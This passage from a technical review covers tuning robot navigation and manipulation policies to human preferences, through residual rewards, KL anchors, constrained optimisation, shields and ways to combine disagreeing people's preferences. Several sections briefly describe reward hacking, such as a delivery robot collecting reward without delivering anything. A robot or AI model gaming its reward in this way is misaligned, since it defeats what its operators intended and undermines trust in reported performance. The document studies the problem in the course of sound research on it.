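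On a button-pressing task, the robot's success rate stalled at 20% when the team fine-tuned a reward learned from demonstrations, but reached 100% when they froze that reward and added a correction. Adding a correction also made the robot less sensitive to wrong answers. With 10% of the answers wrong, a correction on top of a simple formula succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 16% for a method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. With 15% wrong, the rates fell to 46% and 2%.

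The correction could even make up for a badly wrong starting reward. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of their formula, so it rewarded moving away from the button, and the robot still learned to press it every time. They explain that the correction network learned to associate low values of the formula with preferred behaviour. A program answered thousands of questions here, so a team with a few hundred human answers shouldn't expect the same result.

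Five volunteers answered 400 questions in a separate test on opening a window. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often with the correction than when it had no starting reward. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward above the animation to guide the volunteers. Showing people such numbers in the grid delivery game brought their answers closer to the formula, so these volunteers' answers were probably cleaner than they would have been without the numbers.

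Cao and colleagues also moved policies from simulation to a real Franka arm, again with synthetic labels. After 600,000 training steps, the arm trained with a starting reward picked up a block and carried it to a target in 85% of attempts, while the arm trained without one never succeeded. On the easier task of pushing the block, the success rates were 70% with the starting reward and 50% without it after 600,000 steps, and 95% and 90% after 800,000. A good starting reward therefore saves training time on easy tasks, and a robot may not learn a hard task without one.

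On the reward-hacking problems, by contrast, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that residual reward models often did poorly even after many comparisons. The starting reward leads the robot into bad behaviour, and pairs drawn only from the robot's own runs seldom include anything better. Giving the residual model the three-term loss closed the gap only on the highway problem, so the comparisons with a reference policy also seem to matter. However, Hatgis-Kessell's team ran both methods themselves and chose problems that suit their own method.

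### When people's answers overrule the task

Cao and colleagues present the residual model as an improvement on the 2023 method of Marta and colleagues because it needs no hand-tuned weight to balance the task against people's preferences. But it must fit people's answers using the baseline reward and the correction together, which makes it sensitive to what people were asked.

Suppose people compare whole routes in the corridor and judge only the robot's manner. The fitted totals must then differ by as much as the preference returns do, so C scores 3 points above A and 1 point above B. With enough answers, the correction will cancel the entire task return, as it must to produce these differences, and the robot will take the long way round. If people instead weigh manner against delivery time in every answer, the totals reproduce their trade-off and nobody has to choose λ.

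A team that uses a residual reward should therefore ask people to judge the whole run. If the team wants people to judge only manner, it should fit the preference reward separately and combine it with the starting reward in a weighted sum. Cao and colleagues' model limits the correction to 1 point per step, which gives some protection if the team asks the wrong question. The method first rescales the starting reward to a standard deviation of 1, so a rare and heavy collision penalty will usually be far larger than any correction at that step. The correction can still outweigh small rewards for progress.

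A similar choice arises between FLoRA and reward repair. Both add something learned to the old reward, but FLoRA keeps the addition simple because it is designed for cases where the old reward is right but incomplete. Repair allows any correction that the answers support, because the old reward may be wrong. An easy way to decide between them is to watch the baseline policy. If the delivery robot reaches the door reliably and only its manner needs to change, a small addition is safer. If it has found a way to collect reward without delivering anything, adapting its style will not help, and the engineers need to repair the reward first.

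### Staying close to the old policy

Designers can also protect the policy itself, which is the only option if the robot learned by copying people and never had a reward. They keep a copy of the old policy as an anchor and penalise the new one for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a choice among several actions, it is:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

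π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and the sum runs over the actions. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. It grows as π puts more probability on actions that π₀ seldom takes, and it is infinite if π takes an action that π₀ never takes. Training maximises the preference return minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps π closer to π₀.

For a single choice, such as which route to take, the best policy has an exact formula:

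π*(a) = π₀(a) · e^(R(a)/β) / Z

R(a) is the preference return of option a, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy π* is best because, for any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest, at zero, when π equals π*.

To apply this to the corridor, we need a reference policy that doesn't always take route A. Suppose it chooses each route with a probability proportional to e raised to that route's task return. This maximum-entropy policy collects reward while keeping its choices as varied as it can. The table shows what the robot does as the anchor gets weaker.

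| β | Route A | Route B | Route C | Route D | Average task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 70% | 26% | 1% | 3% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 45% | 45% | 4% | 7% | 9.2 |
| 1 | 22% | 60% | 8% | 10% | 8.8 |
| 1/3 | 0.3% | 44% | 44% | 11% | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 11% | 84% | 4% | 6.4 |

The robot hardly changes its behavior when the anchor is strong, but takes the detour almost every time when the anchor is weak, because then only the preference return counts. In between, it mixes its routes, which a person in the corridor may dislike. At β = 1, the robot still passes the person at 0.4 m in more than a fifth of its runs.

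Routes A and B are equally likely at β = 2, and routes B and C at β = 1/3. With the weighted sum, the robot switched between the same pairs at λ = 0.5 and λ = 3, so λ = 1/β in this example. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain the connection in *Residual Policy Gradient*. A maximum-entropy policy takes actions with higher task returns more often, so the logarithm of its probabilities contains the same information as the task reward. Penalising departures from the policy therefore has the same effect as adding the task reward back in.

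The equivalence holds only if the reference policy is of this kind. A baseline policy that always takes route A gives the other routes zero probability, so the formula keeps the robot on A at every β, whatever people prefer. A nearly fixed policy is almost as bad, because its tiny probabilities for B, C and D may be artifacts of training rather than a sign of how good those routes are.

The KL penalty also measures how much the robot's behaviour changes, not how much worse it does the task. Passing everyone on the left instead of the right would be a large change, but it may not affect the task at all. The robot could cause a collision just by braking one step later than usual, which the penalty would count as a small change. Designers who need a guarantee about successes or collisions have to set a minimum for task performance directly.

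### Policy customisation without the old reward

In *Residual Q-Learning*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2023) use the term policy customisation for the general problem of adapting a robot's working policy to meet a new requirement while keeping the character of the old policy. The developers may not have the reward behind the old policy, for instance because the robot learned from demonstrations.

Their solution relies on Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the return that the robot can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Residual Q-learning doesn't learn the Q-values for the combined objective from scratch. It learns only the difference Q_R between the new values and the old ones. In the simplest case, where the old and new policies are equally random, the update for an action a in state s is:

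Q_R(s, a) = λ · r_preference(s, a) + γ · E[ τ log Σ π₀(a′|s′) e^(Q_R(s′, a′)/τ) ]

E is the average over the possible next states s′, the sum runs over the actions a′ available there, and τ is the temperature, which sets how random the policies are. The logarithm of the sum acts as a soft maximum, giving a value close to the highest Q_R in the next state but weighting each action by how often the old policy would take it. The new policy multiplies the old probability of each action by e^(Q_R/τ), as in the formula for a single choice.

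The update doesn't include the task reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that it needs only the old policy and the added reward. The old policy's probabilities already contain the necessary information about the task reward. In the corridor example, the old policy takes A 70% of the time and B 26%. The logarithm of the ratio is 1, which is the difference between the task returns of A and B.

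Wang and colleagues extended the idea to policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, and tested it on three simulated robots. The half cheetah had to run while keeping one leg joint close to a set angle, the four-legged "ant" had to run both forward and sideways, and the one-legged hopper had to move forward and jump higher. The plain KL anchor uses one coefficient both to keep the new policy close to the old one and to keep it random, while the residual version lets engineers set the two separately. The table gives the average return on the original task and on the added one.

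| Policy | Half cheetah: original | Half cheetah: added | Ant: original | Ant: added | Hopper: original | Hopper: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 5,897 | −540 | 4,581 | 294 | 3,689 | 1,444 |
| New reward, no anchor | −1,150 | −164 | 726 | 3,614 | 2,224 | 1,490 |
| KL anchor | 5,776 | −358 | 369 | 3,651 | 2,400 | 1,464 |
| Residual anchor | 5,845 | −356 | 1,341 | 4,227 | 2,952 | 1,450 |
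| Trained on both rewards | 6,011 | −455 | 3,543 | 2,642 | 3,669 | 1,474 |

Without an anchor, the half cheetah stopped running, since it could easily hold its leg in place while standing still. With either anchor, it kept about 98% or more of its original return, and the added return improved by a third.

On the ant, training with the KL anchor retained less of the original task than training with no anchor. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the anchor had almost no influence on training. The residual anchor's coefficient was a hundred times larger. The policy trained with it earned a higher total return than the old policy but still lost 71% of the original return, which an engineer looking only at the total would miss.

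The hopper is the most worrying case. Every version with an anchor lost at least 700 points on the original task and gained 20 or fewer on the added one, so leaving the old policy alone would have been better. The policy trained on both rewards shows that the two tasks hardly conflict, so the loss must come from the method. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the assumption that the old policy is an optimal maximum-entropy policy. Their policies also use the same amount of randomness in every situation, so an action's probability mostly reflects how far it is from the usual action and is a poor measure of how much it would harm the task.

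For the delivery robot, these results favour keeping the baseline reward in training whenever the engineers have it. The old policy represents the task less precisely and is mainly useful when no reward exists.

Related methods differ in where the added reward comes from and when the robot uses it. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) adjusts the robot's actions during operation without changing the policy's network. It plans a few moves ahead using both the added reward and the old policy's probabilities. *MEReQ* (2024) infers the added reward from moments when a person takes control. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, the person only has to press an emergency stop. Each press ends the run and counts as a reward of −1, and residual Q-learning then updates the policy to avoid such moments. People in a corridor could give this kind of feedback without watching any clips, but a stop button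 records only what they refuse to tolerate, and someone mildly annoyed by a pass at 0.5 m probably won't press it.

### Teaching a robot arm to pick up a cup by its handle

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, applied an anchor of this kind to a real robot arm with no baseline reward. The arm's visuomotor policy, which turns camera images directly into movements, learned each of three tasks from 100 demonstrations in which people handled the objects in several ways. The robot could pick up a cup, but it often put its gripper inside the cup instead of using the handle. It also squeezed bags of chips in the middle and held forks by the tines.

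The team used direct preference optimisation, a method from language models that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate stage of reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best anchored policy and solves it for the reward:

R(a) = β log [ π(a) / π₀(a) ] + β log Z

The last term is the same for every action sequence that starts from the same camera image, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one sequence's reward from another's. The resulting loss contains only the two policies and people's choices. Training makes the movements people prefer more likely relative to the reference policy. Training the arm this way needs no simulator, which helps with objects such as chip bags that are hard to simulate.

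But the method still needs many comparisons, and Tian and colleagues took about a day to collect 200 for a single task. Their solution, RAPL, needs only 20 video rankings from a person. It uses them to adjust the network that processes the images, so that videos the person likes about equally get similar codes. A program then scores any new video by how closely its frames match those of a preferred one, and uses these scores to produce 200 synthetic rankings.

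After training, the team tested each policy on 15 arrangements of the objects, and the user graded the robot's behaviour as good or bad. The table shows the share of good grades.

| Policy | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Chip bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary reward model | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
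| Human rankings only | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL did about as well as training on 100 human rankings on the cup and the chip bag, and somewhat worse on the fork. With 15 trials per task, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials. RAPL's improvement over the original policy is much larger than that, particularly on the cup. An ordinary reward model trained on the same 20 rankings brought almost no improvement, so synthetic labels help only if the reward that produces them is accurate.

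The grades don't separate manner from task success, so they don't measure how well the anchor preserved the robot's ability to pick things up. The original policy generally completed its tasks but in the wrong way, which is the situation an anchor suits best. Its demonstrations also included several ways of handling each object, so training mostly had to make an existing movement more frequent. If every demonstrator had reached inside the cup, the policy would hardly ever have grasped the handle, and the user would have had few such grasps to prefer.

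## Deciding how much task performance to give up

To directly control how many parcels arrive late or how often the robot hits someone, designers need to compare policies on both returns, decide which combinations of returns they can accept, and train the robot to achieve one of them.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose the corridor had a fifth route with a task return of 8 and a preference return of 1.5. Route B, with returns of 9 and 2, would dominate it, so nobody would have a reason to choose the fifth route. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and all four original routes are on it.

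The weighted sum can't select all four routes, because no value of λ gives route D the highest score. D scores higher than B only if 7 + 2.2λ > 9 + 2λ, which requires λ above 10, and higher than C only if 7 + 2.2λ > 6 + 3λ, which requires λ below 1.25.

Plotting preference return against task return shows why. The straight line from B to C passes through a preference return of 2.67 at a task return of 7, and route D, at 2.2, lies below it. For any positive λ, B or C scores at least as well as every point on the line between them, and so better than any point below that line, including D. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) calls the part of the front that weighted sums can reach the convex coverage set.

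The weighted sum can exclude good options as well as arguably poor ones like D, which gives up two points of task return to gain 0.2 in preference return over B. If D had a preference return of 2.6, it would give people most of the benefit of C without the long detour, but still no λ would select it.

### A floor under the task return

Designers can instead set a minimum for the task and ask for the best manner that meets it:

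maximise J_preference(π) subject to J_task(π) ≥ 7

J is the expected return of policy π on each objective. This kind of problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that many studies of safe reinforcement learning use such processes to express safety requirements.

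| Floor on task return | Routes that meet it | Best of these on preference |
|---|---|---|
| Above 9, up to 10 | A | A |
| Above 7, up to 9 | A, B | B |
| Above 6, up to 7 | A, B, D | D |
| 6 or less | A, B, C, D | C |

Each route, including D, can be selected with a suitable floor on task return. The same is true of any policy on a Pareto front with two objectives. If the floor equals the policy's own task return, no other policy can meet the floor and do better on preference, because it would then dominate a policy on the front, and policies on the front are undominated by definition.

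A floor is also easier to discuss than λ. A building manager probably has no opinion on whether λ should be 1 or 2, but may well have one on how many deliveries should arrive within two minutes. The drawback is that task performance above the floor doesn't affect the choice. With a floor of 7, the robot selects D over B, although B would bring two more points of task return for a loss of only 0.2. Designers who saw the whole table would probably raise the floor to 8, so it is better to estimate the front before choosing a floor.

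The usual way to train under a floor is to turn it into a price. The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the objective, multiplied by a number κ that is never negative:

L(π, κ) = J_preference(π) + κ · [ J_task(π) − 7 ]

The algorithm alternates between training the policy to raise L at the current κ and adjusting κ, which it raises if the task return is below 7 and lowers if the return is above 7. For any fixed κ above zero, maximizing L is equivalent to maximizing the weighted sum with λ = 1/κ. But here the algorithm searches for the weight, so the engineer only has to supply the floor on task return.

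Because the algorithm still optimises a weighted sum, it can't find D. When κ is below 1/3, the best policy takes route C, whose task return is 1 below the floor, so κ rises. Above 1/3, it takes B, whose task return is 2 above the floor, so κ falls. If each change in κ is proportional to the distance from the floor, one update on B cancels two updates on C. The robot therefore ends up taking B one third of the time and C two thirds. Its average task return is exactly 7, and its average preference return is 2.67, compared with 2.2 for D.

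On average, this mixture is better than D, but two trips out of three have a task return of 6, which is below the floor. That is acceptable if the floor stands for something that adds up over many trips, such as battery use or staff costs, but not if the building has promised every recipient a delivery within a certain time. People in the corridor would also find the robot harder to predict.

Engineers can enforce the floor on every trip by subtracting a large penalty at the end if the task return is below 7. With a penalty of 5, route C's score drops from 3 to −2, and route D has the highest score, at 2.2. The robot's state must then include the task return it has collected so far, because that return affects whether it can take a detour and still finish with at least 7. Chance events, such as a crowd at the door, may still push some trips below the floor whatever the robot does.

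### One policy for many trade-offs

If engineers fix the weight or the floor before training, they have to retrain the robot to change the balance. They can avoid this by training a policy that takes the weights as an input. The training program draws new weights for each run, gives them to the policy along with the sensor readings, and uses them to calculate the reward, so the policy learns which behaviour goes with which weights.

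*Promptable Behaviors* used this design for a simulated robot that searches houses for an object. The robot had five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety, which meant avoiding collisions and places where it could get stuck. The table shows how often the robot found the object in 100 test runs per setting, with one objective given four times the weight of each of the others.

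| Objective with extra weight | Success rate | Average length of a run (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 86 |
| Saving time | 56% | 52 |
| Short path | 65% | 115 |
| Exploring the house | 68% | 159 |
| Seeing objects | 65% | 95 |
| Safety | 50% | 52 |

The paper treats success as a default expectation and leaves it out of the list of preferences. Yet the success rate was 18 percentage points lower with extra weight on safety than with extra weight on exploration. The short runs suggest that the robot often stopped searching too early when safety had extra weight. A designer could measure the success rate at each setting before letting users adjust the weights, then offer only the settings that meet a minimum rate.

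Users also need a way to find their weights. *Promptable Behaviors* compared three methods, using the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and those of human experts, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. One demonstration gave 0.71, and a written instruction that ChatGPT translated into weights gave 0.61 at best. Comparisons of single runs gave 0.36 after 50 answers and 0.90 after 500. The best result, 0.94, came from 25 questions that each compared two pairs of runs, where both runs in a pair used the same weights. Two examples of a style make it easier to recognise than one, but these 25 questions require watching 100 runs, as many as 50 comparisons of single runs.

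These scores look better than they are, because the weights can't be negative. If an expert split all the weight equally between two of the five objectives, always guessing five equal weights would score 0.63. The human evaluation is easier to interpret. Participants read a scenario and chose between a run made for it and one made for a different scenario. They chose the intended run 65% of the time with the best method and 60% with ChatGPT, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

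Dance and Choi (2020) developed Naver Labs Europe's adjustable policy, which has seven parameters. Four are the maximum speeds and accelerations for driving and turning. The other three set the shortest acceptable time to a collision with a moving person or robot, the penalty for going below it, and the penalty for an emergency stop. In their simulations, the difference in reward between the adjustable network and a network trained for a single setting was negligible.

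Five people each answered 20 comparison queries about a robot serving drinks in a café, and a program searched for the parameters they would like best. The same five people then preferred the result to randomly chosen parameters in 28 of 30 pairs of videos. The random parameters came from ranges that an expert considered plausible, but the test doesn't show that the result was better than the expert's own best guess or that other customers would agree.

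*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) lets the weights depend on the situation. A vision-language model describes the camera image, including the type of room, the lighting and whether people are present. A language model turns conversational requests into written rules, such as keeping further away from people in a certain room. A second language model uses the rules and the description to set four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance to objects, distance to people and speed. A navigation policy trained in advance takes these weights as input.

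The team tested the system on a Toyota service robot in three places, with five runs per setting. The last column estimates the duration by dividing the average path length by the average speed.

| Place | Preference | Speed (m/s) | Average distance to people (m) | Path length (m) | Rough duration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | None | 0.23 | 1.01 | 2.82 | 12 |
| Office | Stay far from people | 0.17 | 1.25 | 2.66 | 16 |
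| Office | Drive slowly near people | 0.09 | 1.07 | 2.83 | 31 |
| Home | None | 0.24 | 1.42 | 3.26 | 14 |
| Home | Stay far from people | 0.09 | 2.01 | 3.88 | 43 |
| Home | Take the shortest path | 0.09 | 1.94 | 2.96 | 33 |
| Supermarket | None | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.31 | 12 |
| Supermarket | Stay far from people | 0.12 | 1.23 | 3.28 | 27 |
| Supermarket | Stay far from glass bottles | 0.19 | – | 2.59 | 14 |

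Each request changed the quantity it targeted in the intended direction. The request to stay far from people increased the robot's average distance from them by between 0.24 m and 0.59 m. In the supermarket, the average distance to the bottles rose from 0.94 m to 1.06 m.

These changes reduce performance more than the path lengths suggest. At home, the path grew by 19% when the robot stayed far from people, but the trip took about three times as long because the robot also slowed down. Asking for the shortest path more than doubled the trip time, which is probably not what a person who asks for efficiency wants. It also kept the robot almost as far from people as asking for distance did. The effect of adjusting one of the four weights depends on the other three.

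The distance figures also have a weakness because they are averages over the run. A robot that moves slowly while far from a person raises its average without passing them at a greater distance. The closest approach, which de Heuvel and colleagues measured, would show whether the robot passed farther away.

Setting the weights also takes time. Describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average and choosing the weights took another 3.3, together about as long as an entire trip without preferences. The navigation policy keeps running on the old weights in the meantime, so if the robot comes round a corner and meets someone, it may pass them before the new weights arrive. This kind of system is better suited to lasting conditions, such as a hospital ward at night, than to sudden encounters.

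None of this recovers route D, because a policy trained on weighted sums has the same gap as the weighted sum itself, however finely a user can adjust the input. Sethuraman and colleagues describe the change between styles as continuous. That may be true of passing distance, but a change from one corridor to another must be abrupt.

### Limits that no preference can outweigh

A weighted sum lets gains in preference return offset any task penalty, including the penalty for collisions. Suppose a collision carries a 10-point penalty and the weight on preference return, λ, is 3. One extra point of preference return then adds 3 points to the sum, enough to offset a 30% chance of a collision. No designer would knowingly make this trade, but an algorithm that maximises the sum will.

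One remedy is to rank the objectives. In a lexicographic order, the algorithm first finds the policies that are best on the most important objective and uses the next objective only to choose among them. For a delivery robot, the order could be avoiding injury, then completing the delivery, then behaving politely.

Ranking the task strictly above people's preferences gives those preferences almost no influence, because they only break ties. In the corridor, route A alone has the best task return, so the robot takes it. Designers therefore allow some slack. If they accept any route within 1 point of the best task return, the robot can choose between A and B, and it takes B. With a slack of 3 points it takes D, and with 4 points it takes C.

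Slack sets a floor that moves with the best achievable result. If building work lengthened every route and the best task return fell to 6, a fixed floor of 7 would rule out every route, while a slack of 1 would allow any route with a return of at least 5. The standard for injuries should be fixed, however, because a robot that can't drive safely in a crowded corridor should wait rather than drive just because it can be nearly as safe as possible there.

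Sethuraman and colleagues call reaching the goal and avoiding collisions non-negotiable. Their vector has no weight for either, so a user can't make them less important, and they prompt the language model to reject rules that conflict with them. This blocks explicit requests to drive into people. The trained policy could still do so, because it learned to avoid collisions from rewards, and the prompt doesn't affect how well it learned.

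A cap on speed gives a firmer guarantee. In Dance and Choi's system, the network outputs a fraction, and the program multiplies it by the maximum speed. The robot can't command a higher speed, even if doing so would earn more reward or training goes badly. Dance and Choi point out that such limits are notoriously difficult to impose through rewards. In the café, though, people's answers determined the maximum speed, within a range that the expert had set and no answer could change.

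#### Shields

Keeping a minimum distance from people is harder than capping speed, because the right action depends on what happens next. A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. Utrecht University's *Lecture 4* describes how engineers build one from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the robot's surroundings. The shield looks several steps ahead to check whether an action would make a violation unavoidable. It can either remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses or replace the chosen action if it is unsafe.

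The shield needs to look ahead because a robot can't stop instantly. A robot that drives at 1 m/s and brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 1 m to stop, so a shield that reacts only at the minimum distance is too late to maintain it.

In the corridor, a shield with a minimum distance of 0.6 m would rule out route A whatever the weights. With the task reward alone (λ = 0), the robot would then take route B. The weights would still affect the choice between B and C.

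A shield can also leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose a person walks down the middle of a corridor 2.2 m wide, and the robot is 0.5 m wide. As the robot passes, its centre can be at most 0.85 m from the person's centre, so a shield that requires 0.9 m between the centres blocks every way past. If the person walks towards the robot, even standing still will eventually break the rule. Engineers must decide in advance what the robot should do when the shield permits no action. They could let it stop, or relax the distance while it moves very slowly.

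The guarantee also depends on the model of people's movements. If the model assumes that people walk straight ahead, the guarantee doesn't cover someone who steps sideways to read a notice. If it assumes that people might do anything, the robot has to keep so far away that it can hardly use the corridor.

#### Safety standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes separate standards for different kinds of robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and its 2025 edition includes rules for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. Both require a risk assessment, in which engineers identify the hazards of a robot's intended use and reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

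The rules for shared industrial workspaces describe two kinds of protection that are also useful to know for other robots. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stay far enough from a person to stop before reaching them. The required distance grows with the speeds of the robot and the person, and with the time the robot needs to react and brake. Someone who walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in the half second the robot might take to stop. With power and force limiting, contact is allowed, but its force and pressure must stay below limits that differ between parts of the body.

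Safety standards concern injury, and a robot can meet them while still startling everyone it passes. People's preferences can therefore justify more distance or a lower speed than a standard requires, but never less distance or a higher speed than it allows.

### Learning a limit from people

The distance needed to prevent injury can be calculated from speeds and braking times, but how much distance makes people feel safe has to be learned from them. For this purpose, Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) built a shield with adjustable strictness in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that formally verified shields are usually too restrictive because they assume an adversarial environment.

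*Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback* (Pek, 2022) describes a procedure with two loops. The inner loop trains a policy under the current shield. The outer loop shows people examples of the policy and asks them to rate it on a scale from "very unsafe" to "very safe". For the robot near people, the shield's parameter is the minimum distance. A program converts each rating into a suggested value for this parameter, where "fine" means no change, and uses it to update a bell-shaped probability distribution over the parameter. The loops repeat until the distribution hardly changes.

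Suppose the distribution starts with an average of 0.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Five people's ratings then yield five values that average 0.8 m, and the program assumes that individual values also have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Bayes' rule gives the starting average the same weight as each of the five values, so the new average is (5 × 0.8 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.75 m, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.08 m.

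Marta and colleagues report that the method arrived at policies that people perceived as safe in two user studies with a mobile robot. Pek reports that in a simulated moon landing, where the shield limited use of the main engine, the parameter still settled when half of the simulated feedback was random, though it took longer.

However, an average is a questionable basis for a limit. If three of the five people wanted 0.6 m and two wanted 1.1 m, their average would also be 0.8 m, and the shield would let the robot come much too close to two of them. The small standard deviation would not reveal this, because it measures how precisely the program has estimated the average, not how much people differ. A team that wants a limit most people can accept should set it near the upper end of what they ask for. Engineers should also use the ratings only to tighten a limit based on physical safety,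 since people may rate a near miss as safe if they didn't notice the danger.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) has people label behaviour as safe or unsafe instead of rating it numerically, because people find such labels more intuitive and give them more consistently. They give this feedback between rounds of training, so nobody has to watch the robot in real time.

In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people correct a moving robot with directions such as "left" or "right". The robot plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. It must keep a function of the planned movement below zero, and the corrections determine the function's weights. Only the direction of a correction counts, so it doesn't matter if someone pushes too hard. Each correction rules out some of the possible weights. The method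 has an upper limit on the number of corrections it can need, and if no weights fit, it reports that the engineers' list of features can't express what the person means by safe. In tests that included a robot arm pouring water, a few tens of corrections were enough.

The planner minimises the task cost J plus a barrier:

J − γ ln(−g)

The barrier adds nothing when g is −1, 2.3γ when g is −0.1, and 6.9γ when g is −0.001, and it grows without bound as g approaches zero. No finite gain in task performance is therefore enough to justify breaking the rule, whereas a large enough gain could outweigh a fixed penalty. A smaller γ lets the robot come closer to the limit before the barrier has much effect.

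Kazantzidis and colleagues keep safety inside the reward but make it count for more. Their users say which of two clips they prefer and whether safety is the reason. An ordinary preference gets a label of, say, 0.75, and one based on safety gets a label of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, training on a label of 0.75 stops widening the gap between the two clips' rewards at about 1.1, while training on a label of 1 keeps widening it. They find that using these reasons can make the robot safer, though performance or other aspects of safety may get worse. The stronger preference for safety is still not a limit, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

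### Whose preferences set the weights

The recipient of a parcel, the operator who pays for the robot and a bystander in the corridor may each want a different balance. Suppose the recipient's preferred balance corresponds to λ = 0.2, the operator's to λ = 1 and the bystander's to λ = 5. The recipient then prefers route A, the operator route B and the bystander route C.

Averaging the three weights gives λ = 2.07 and route B. But the result depends on who answers and how a program combines the answers. With ten recipients and one bystander, the average weight is 0.64, which still gives B, while the median is 0.2, which gives A. Neither calculation is more correct, and most methods make this choice implicitly. Dance and Choi combined five people's answers into one setting, and listed differences between people as something a better model should include. Sethuraman and colleagues' system replaces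 any stored rule that a new request contradicts, so the last person to speak decides. They suggest asking the user about such conflicts instead.

#### Separate rewards for people who disagree

*MORAL* learns a separate reward for each of several experts from their demonstrations. It scales each reward by the return of a policy that imitates that expert, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate. It then learns how much weight to give each reward. The robot trains on the current best guess of the weights, a person compares two of its runs, and the method updates the guess with Bayes' rule. Engineers can also include a hand-written task reward with its own weight.

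In one test, a simulated robot on a small grid could fight a fire or lead six lost people to safety. The task reward covered only fighting the fire. After 25 comparisons, a robot trained with *MORAL* saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps on the fire. A method that learned one reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. Peschl and colleagues suggest that its single network lost what it had learned about the fire as it learned to save people. *MORAL* had an advantage, because it also used the task reward and 50 demonstrations.

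In a larger test that is closer to real disagreement, a robot had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles. One set of demonstrations came from an agent that helped people and another from an agent that cleaned, and both avoided breaking vases. With 25 comparisons per run, *MORAL* found policies that matched most of the requested balances between the three activities.

When Peschl and colleagues trained the robot on the two experts' rewards and always preferred the run that broke more vases, the robot still learned to break fewer, because both rewards penalised broken vases and no combination of positive weights could reverse that. In the tests that included the delivery reward, however, the robot broke more vases as deliveries gained weight, because that reward didn't depend on vases. Agreement between demonstrators therefore protects a shared norm only if every other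 reward in the sum also reflects it, a limitation that a shield doesn't have.

A program gave all the demonstrations and answers in these tests. When one answer in ten was random, the match with the requested balance became clearly worse. As Peschl and colleagues acknowledge, the method also leaves the main political question open, because one person still makes the comparisons that decide between the experts. In the corridor, *MORAL* could learn what the recipient and the bystander each want, but somebody would have to choose who answers the final questions, and the operator is the likely candidate.

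#### A set of policies instead of a compromise

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, train a set of policies instead of choosing a single balance. They address cases where nobody knows who belongs to which group. Their example of hidden context is a person's dominant hand, which may determine which side they want a robot to hand them things on. A model that averages over left- and right-handed people may suit neither group.

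The POPL method treats each answer as an objective. A policy passes an answer if it makes the behaviour the person preferred more likely than the alternative. To select a policy, a program shuffles the answers and goes through them in order. At each answer it keeps only the policies that pass, or all of them if none does, until one policy is left or the answers run out. It repeats this with new shuffles to select more policies, makes small random changes to the selected policies, and starts again.

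In the corridor, a recipient's answer "A over C" contradicts a bystander's answer "C over A". Whichever of the two comes first in a shuffle determines whether the selected policies take A or C, so both kinds of policy survive, even though the program has no record of who gave which answer. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best policy for each group is on the Pareto front of the answers if nobody makes mistakes. With real answers, a mistake can also come first in a shuffle, and the program has no direct way to distinguish a careless answer from one given by a small minority.

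The tests of POPL used simulated robot arms and two artificial groups, one that wanted slow, safe movements and one that wanted speed. Over ten training runs per task, POPL tended to find better policies for each group, and a better compromise between the two, than a method that trained many policies in the usual way.

To use such a set, the robot needs a few answers from the person it is serving. A recipient who orders parcels every week has time to give them, unlike a bystander who meets the robot for five seconds. Personalisation alone therefore favours the people who use the robot over those who only share the corridor with it. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues offer one way to account for people who can't answer. In a test with language models, they scored each response by the 10th percentile of the rewards in the set instead of the average, which gives more weight to the groups that like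 it least. The share of harmful responses fell from 17.6% to 15.0%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 66.1% to 65.7%. A delivery robot could use the same rule when it meets a stranger and switch to the recipient's weights once the corridor is empty.

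## What tests in simulation and on real robots have shown

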